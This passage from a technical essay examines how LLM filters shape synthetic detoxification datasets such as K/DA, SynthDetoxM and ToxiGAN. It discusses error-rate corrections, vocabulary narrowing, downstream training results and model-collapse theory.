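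Prediction-powered inference combines the human count with the filter's verdicts on the candidates that nobody read. In one version, called PPI++, the estimate is:

human share in the sample + λ × (retention rate outside the sample − retention rate in the sample)

The filter accepted 82 of the 200 candidates in the sample (41%) and 346 of the other 800 (43.25%). The sample therefore probably contained slightly too few good candidates. The weight λ depends on how closely the filter's verdicts follow the human labels, and its best value here is about 0.56. The estimate is 39% + 0.56 × 2.25%, or 40.3%, and the margin of error falls to about 5 points.

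The same method works for scores as well as verdicts. The 15 Korean raters scored 50 of K/DA's pairs for consistency. If Jeon and colleagues had published GPT-4 Turbo's average for those 50 pairs, readers could have combined it with the model's scores for the larger sample to estimate more precisely how people would have scored that sample. But Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the human labels come from a different kind of batch than the one being estimated, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula stays accurate as long as the error rates are the same in both.

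### Where the corrections fail

The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by a − f, the difference between the rates at which a filter accepts good and bad candidates, so it is unstable when those rates are close. If a filter accepts 55% of the good candidates and 45% of the bad ones, an error of one percentage point in the retention rate moves the estimate by ten points. The estimate can also be unreliable when the error rates are measured on too few labelled items. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one error rate from only three labelled items, and three of its four corrected percentages were negative.

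A formula can't correct a judge's defect count if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which a judge flagged no defects but people confirmed 23. The formula gave an estimate of zero or less. Yuan and colleagues' filter apparently discarded nothing, so it would pose the same problem.

Even a perfect correction fixes only the estimated rate, not the individual labels. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so its overall rate was off by only 4 points, but correcting that rate would leave all 24 labels wrong. In the invented batch, a developer would learn that about 84 of the 428 accepted candidates are bad but not which ones. To remove them, someone has to read the accepted candidates or run a better filter.

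### What K/DA's pairs taught a model

These calculations count bad pairs but don't measure how much those pairs harm training. Jeon and colleagues tested their dataset, K/DA, by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Korean model on 6,055 of its pairs. The original and fine-tuned models each rewrote 100 offensive sentences from K/DA, KOLD and BEEP, and GPT-4 Turbo scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Source of test sentences | Offensiveness of originals | Offensiveness, untrained model | Offensiveness, trained on K/DA | Consistency, untrained model | Consistency, trained on K/DA |
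|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K/DA | 2.888 | 1.677 | 1.145 | 3.263 | 3.553 |
| KOLD | 2.542 | 1.741 | 1.606 | 2.830 | 3.131 |
| BEEP | 2.112 | 1.481 | 1.580 | 3.158 | 3.474 |

As with the Perspective scores, offensiveness clearly fell only on K/DA's own test sentences. On BEEP, the trained model's output was slightly more offensive than the untrained model's, though the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. Implicit offensiveness also rose on BEEP, from 1.393 to 1.506.

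Consistency rose by about 0.3 on all three test sets. No single gain is convincing, but their average is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Outside K/DA's own test set, the model seems to have learned from training on K/DA to keep more of a sentence's meaning rather than to remove more of the offence.

Jeon and colleagues attribute the poor result on BEEP to the narrow range of neutral sentences they started with, and suggest adding more varied ones. BEEP's sentences were also the mildest of the three sets, and the untrained model had already removed much of their offensiveness, so there was less left to improve.

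These results don't show how much the filters contributed, because Jeon and colleagues didn't train a model on unfiltered pairs. They compared K/DA with the two datasets of comments and abusive responses, and models trained on those datasets did no better overall than the untrained model. But K/DA's candidates were far more consistent than those datasets even before filtering, so a model trained on the unfiltered candidates might also have outperformed the models trained on those datasets.

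A fair test would train one model on 6,055 random candidates, a second on 6,055 that passed only the meaning filter, and a third on 6,055 that passed both filters. A fourth model should train on all of the roughly 25,000 candidates, because filtering also discards most of the data.

### Training on machine-written insults

In K/DA, a model writes the offensive half of each pair. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) tested how well this approach works for openly toxic English. They had five models write toxic versions of neutral sentences from ParaDetox and, separately, of negative film reviews. They trained the same small detoxification model on each of the ten resulting datasets and compared each version with one trained on ParaDetox's human-written toxic sentences. They tested all the models on ParaDetox's test set, using a joint score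 for non-toxicity, similarity to the source and fluency.

| Toxic half of the training pairs | Joint score | Similarity | Different insults in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.481 | 0.634 | 390 |
| Written by models from ParaDetox sentences | 0.428 to 0.459 | 0.619 to 0.645 | 293 to 367 |
| Written by models from film reviews | 0.322 to 0.362 | 0.472 to 0.559 | 326 to 386 |

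Every model trained on synthetic text did worse than the one trained on human text, by 5% to 11% with ParaDetox sentences and by 25% to 33% with film reviews. Pletenev and colleagues attribute this to the synthetic text's narrow vocabulary. Qwen3 32B, for example, used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most common swear word in the human data appeared 6,080 times. After detoxification, 34 different insults remained in the output of the model trained on human text, compared with 36 to 49 for the others.

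Their figures only partly support this explanation. For each of the five writers, the film-review dataset contained more distinct insults than the ParaDetox one, yet it produced a much worse detoxification model. Among the five ParaDetox-based datasets, the number of distinct insults was almost unrelated to the joint score. A narrow vocabulary may explain the small losses, but the large ones must have another main cause.

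That cause is probably a change of meaning. Most of the extra loss came from the similarity score, and Pletenev and colleagues note that adding toxicity to an already negative review often distorts what it says. Film reviews also differ from the comments in the test set. A similar mismatch could explain why K/DA's benefits faded on sentences from other sources.

### Can a filter restore the missing variety?

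A good meaning filter could remove many of the distorted reviews, but Pletenev and colleagues don't describe using one. Vocabulary is harder to fix, because a filter can't add an insult that no candidate contains, and a filter that judges candidates one at a time or in small batches can't detect that a word has already appeared thousands of times.

Filter errors can also narrow the vocabulary of the data. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 good candidates use one familiar insult and 200 use rarer ones. If the filter recognises the familiar insult 90% of the time and the rarer ones 30% of the time, it keeps 720 and 60. The share of rarer insults falls from 20% to under 8%, even though every accepted candidate is good.

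A developer can counteract this by limiting how many accepted candidates use the same insult and by generating more candidates that use other insults. Showing the writer real forum comments, as K/DA does, should also widen the vocabulary, though Jeon and colleagues don't report how many different insults passed the filters.

The way synthetic text is generated also matters. *PersonaHate* (2026) attributes the limited variety of earlier synthetic hate speech to direct prompts and fixed templates, and uses a wide range of invented personas instead. Detectors trained on its data did well on other datasets and performed nearly as well as much larger commercial models. This suggests that synthetic text doesn't have to have a narrow vocabulary. But a detector only has to recognise hate speech, so the result doesn't show that such data would teach a model to rewrite it faithfully.

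### Leaving the insults to people

*SynthDetoxM* avoids the vocabulary problem by starting with real toxic comments and having models write only the neutral versions. Moskovskiy and colleagues trained a multilingual model on this data and compared it with the same model trained on human-written pairs from MultiParaDetox. When both training sets had 400 pairs per language, the synthetic data gave higher joint scores in German (0.460 against 0.446), Spanish (0.402 against 0.344) and Russian (0.475 against 0.472). Training on all the synthetic pairs raised these scores to 0.482, 0.470 and 0.546.

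A second table in the same paper gives different scores for the model trained on human data, such as 0.383 for German, but the model trained on synthetic data still scores higher. The automatic scores are somewhat biased towards the synthetic data, because Moskovskiy and colleagues selected its pairs using measures of toxicity and similarity, the same two kinds of measure that make up most of the joint score. GPT-4o, which had no part in the selection, preferred the output of the model trained on synthetic data in 59% of comparisons and the other model's output in 19%.

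The contrast with Pletenev and colleagues' results makes sense, because the toxic half of each pair is the detoxification model's input. A model trained on pairs with machine-written neutral halves may learn a slightly artificial style, but its inputs are still real insults. If the toxic halves are machine-written, the training data may lack many of the insults the model will have to remove. SynthDetoxM covers only explicit toxicity, and extending its approach to implicit toxicity would require many real implicit insults, which are harder to find.

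### Judges trained on real examples

Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, also keep the language model away from the toxic text, using it only to write neutral sentences that serve as a reference point. A smaller network, first trained on real toxic text, generates the toxic examples, and a second network checks whether they look real and belong to the right category. Its feedback changes how the generator writes, whereas an ordinary filter only discards finished sentences.

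Li and colleagues tested this on hate speech classifiers rather than detoxification models. They kept half of the real training data in four datasets and replaced the rest in different ways. The table shows the average F1 score on toxic classes for two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa.

| Replacement for the missing half | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Text from GPT-4.1 | 42.7 | 45.6 |
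| Text from Mistral, shown real examples | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| Text from ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| The original human-labelled text | 46.4 | 48.8 |

ToxiGAN's text was about as useful as the real text it replaced, while adding text from GPT-4.1 (apparently the small "nano" version) gave worse results than adding none. Li and colleagues suspect that safety training makes such models write bland text that is of little use for training a classifier. When they removed the language model's neutral sentences from ToxiGAN, the scores fell to 44.3 and 47.0, so the language model helped even though it wrote nothing toxic.

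Filtering with a classifier trained on real examples doesn't guarantee useful data. In *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024) had versions of GPT-3 write toxic and harmless texts, then filtered them with classifiers trained on the original human-labelled data. They kept a text if the classifier gave it the intended label with at least 0.7 confidence. On one hate speech dataset, the filter kept 96% of the harmless texts but discarded 96% of the supposedly toxic ones, leaving 41,790 harmless texts and 1,521 toxic ones.

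Adding the surviving texts to the original data didn't improve hate speech detection, and it lowered the best classifier's F1 score on that dataset from 92.6 to 84.2. The unequal class sizes may have contributed, because the loss was smaller when Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz used synthetic texts only to top up the smaller class. The same method raised one classifier's score on patronising language from 71.5 to 73.7, but they didn't test whether the gain was statistically significant.

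Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz think the shortage of toxic text is probably due to GPT-3's filter against harmful output. The classifier that selected the texts may have been a second obstacle. A classifier is most confident about texts similar to those it learned from, so the texts it accepts are likely to teach the next classifier little that is new. They also warn that when one biased model filters another's output, a third model trained on the filtered text can pick up the biases of both.

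### How good does a filter have to be?

Researchers have studied this question mathematically because of model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models train on text written by models. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed a simple case in which a model labels items as one of two classes and a filter discards some of the labels. With unlimited data, a new model trained on the remaining labels becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

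1 / (1 + f/a)

Above this threshold, the model becomes perfectly wrong. Below it, good items outnumber bad ones after filtering. Without a filter, f and a are equal and the threshold is 50%. For the filter in the invented example, the threshold is 86%, so the batch with 60% bad candidates would be well below it.

This is far too optimistic for detoxification. With two classes, a model can still learn the right one because right labels outnumber wrong ones. A rewriting model can learn more than one behaviour, so training it on 80% faithful rewrites and 20% replies may teach it to do both. The theorem also assumes that the filter makes its mistakes independently. If the 84 bad pairs in the example all misuse the same nickname and only ten good pairs use it correctly, the model will probably learn the wrong meaning, even though good pairs outnumber bad ones four to one overall.

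The threshold was still a useful guide in Feng and colleagues' experiments. They trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, which are properties of number grids, and used its answers to train new models. A new model trained on ten million unfiltered answers was worse than the original. New models overtook the original once the threshold reached about 0.65, which a filter can achieve by keeping every right answer and 54% of the wrong ones. So even a weak filter can help if its errors are random.

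The original model ranked its own answers poorly. When it produced 50 candidate answers to a problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the one it assigned the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time, no better than the 20.2% it achieved with a single answer. K/DA also generates several versions of each sentence, which helps only if the filter can pick out the good ones. However, GPT-4 Turbo had definitions and examples to use, not just its own probabilities.

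In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries and kept those that a model found most predictable. A model trained on the summaries Llama 2 selected improved on the original, while one trained on the stronger Llama 3's selection did about as well as one trained on a random selection. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favoured examples that were easy to learn from. For insults, this preference would have a drawback as well as a benefit, because the most predictable insults are also the most common.

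### Repeated training and stricter filters

The effects of a biased filter can build up if a developer repeats the cycle of filtering and training. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that, for a simple statistical model, repeated training on filtered data gradually moves the model towards whatever the filter treats as correct. The model usually improves at first because the filter removes random errors. Later the improvement stops or reverses, unless the filter is unbiased.

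Yi and colleagues observed the early gains and the plateau in a model that drew handwritten digits. It started with 500 real images and trained for 40 rounds on its own filtered drawings. The drawings became much better but remained worse than those of a model trained on 60,000 real images, partly because the filter rejected too many of the less common ways of drawing a digit. They selected the best 10% of drawings for each digit separately, since otherwise most of the selected drawings would have been of the easy digits. A developer could likewise select the best examples of mockery, community slang and disguised swear words separately.

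K/DA has gone through only one round so far, and its pairs were used to train a different model from the one that wrote them. But Jeon and colleagues plan to fine-tune open models to both write and filter pairs. If they train those models on K/DA's accepted pairs, what GPT-4 Turbo classified as an implicit insult will also shape the next dataset.

Stricter filtering doesn't always produce a better model. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) studied a filter that measures every error exactly and accepts only answers within a chosen tolerance. When training updated only part of the model, as many low-compute fine-tuning methods do, tightening the tolerance first reduced the new model's error and then increased it. The tighter filter accepted fewer examples, and under some conditions these were mostly ones that the original model already handled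 well.

Their proof covers linear regression, so K/DA's developers can't use it to decide where to set their filters. It does support their decision to reject the strictest tone prompt, which would have left fewer than 400 pairs from the same candidates. A developer can look for the best setting by training small models on the output of loose, medium and strict filters, then testing them on offensive sentences that people wrote.
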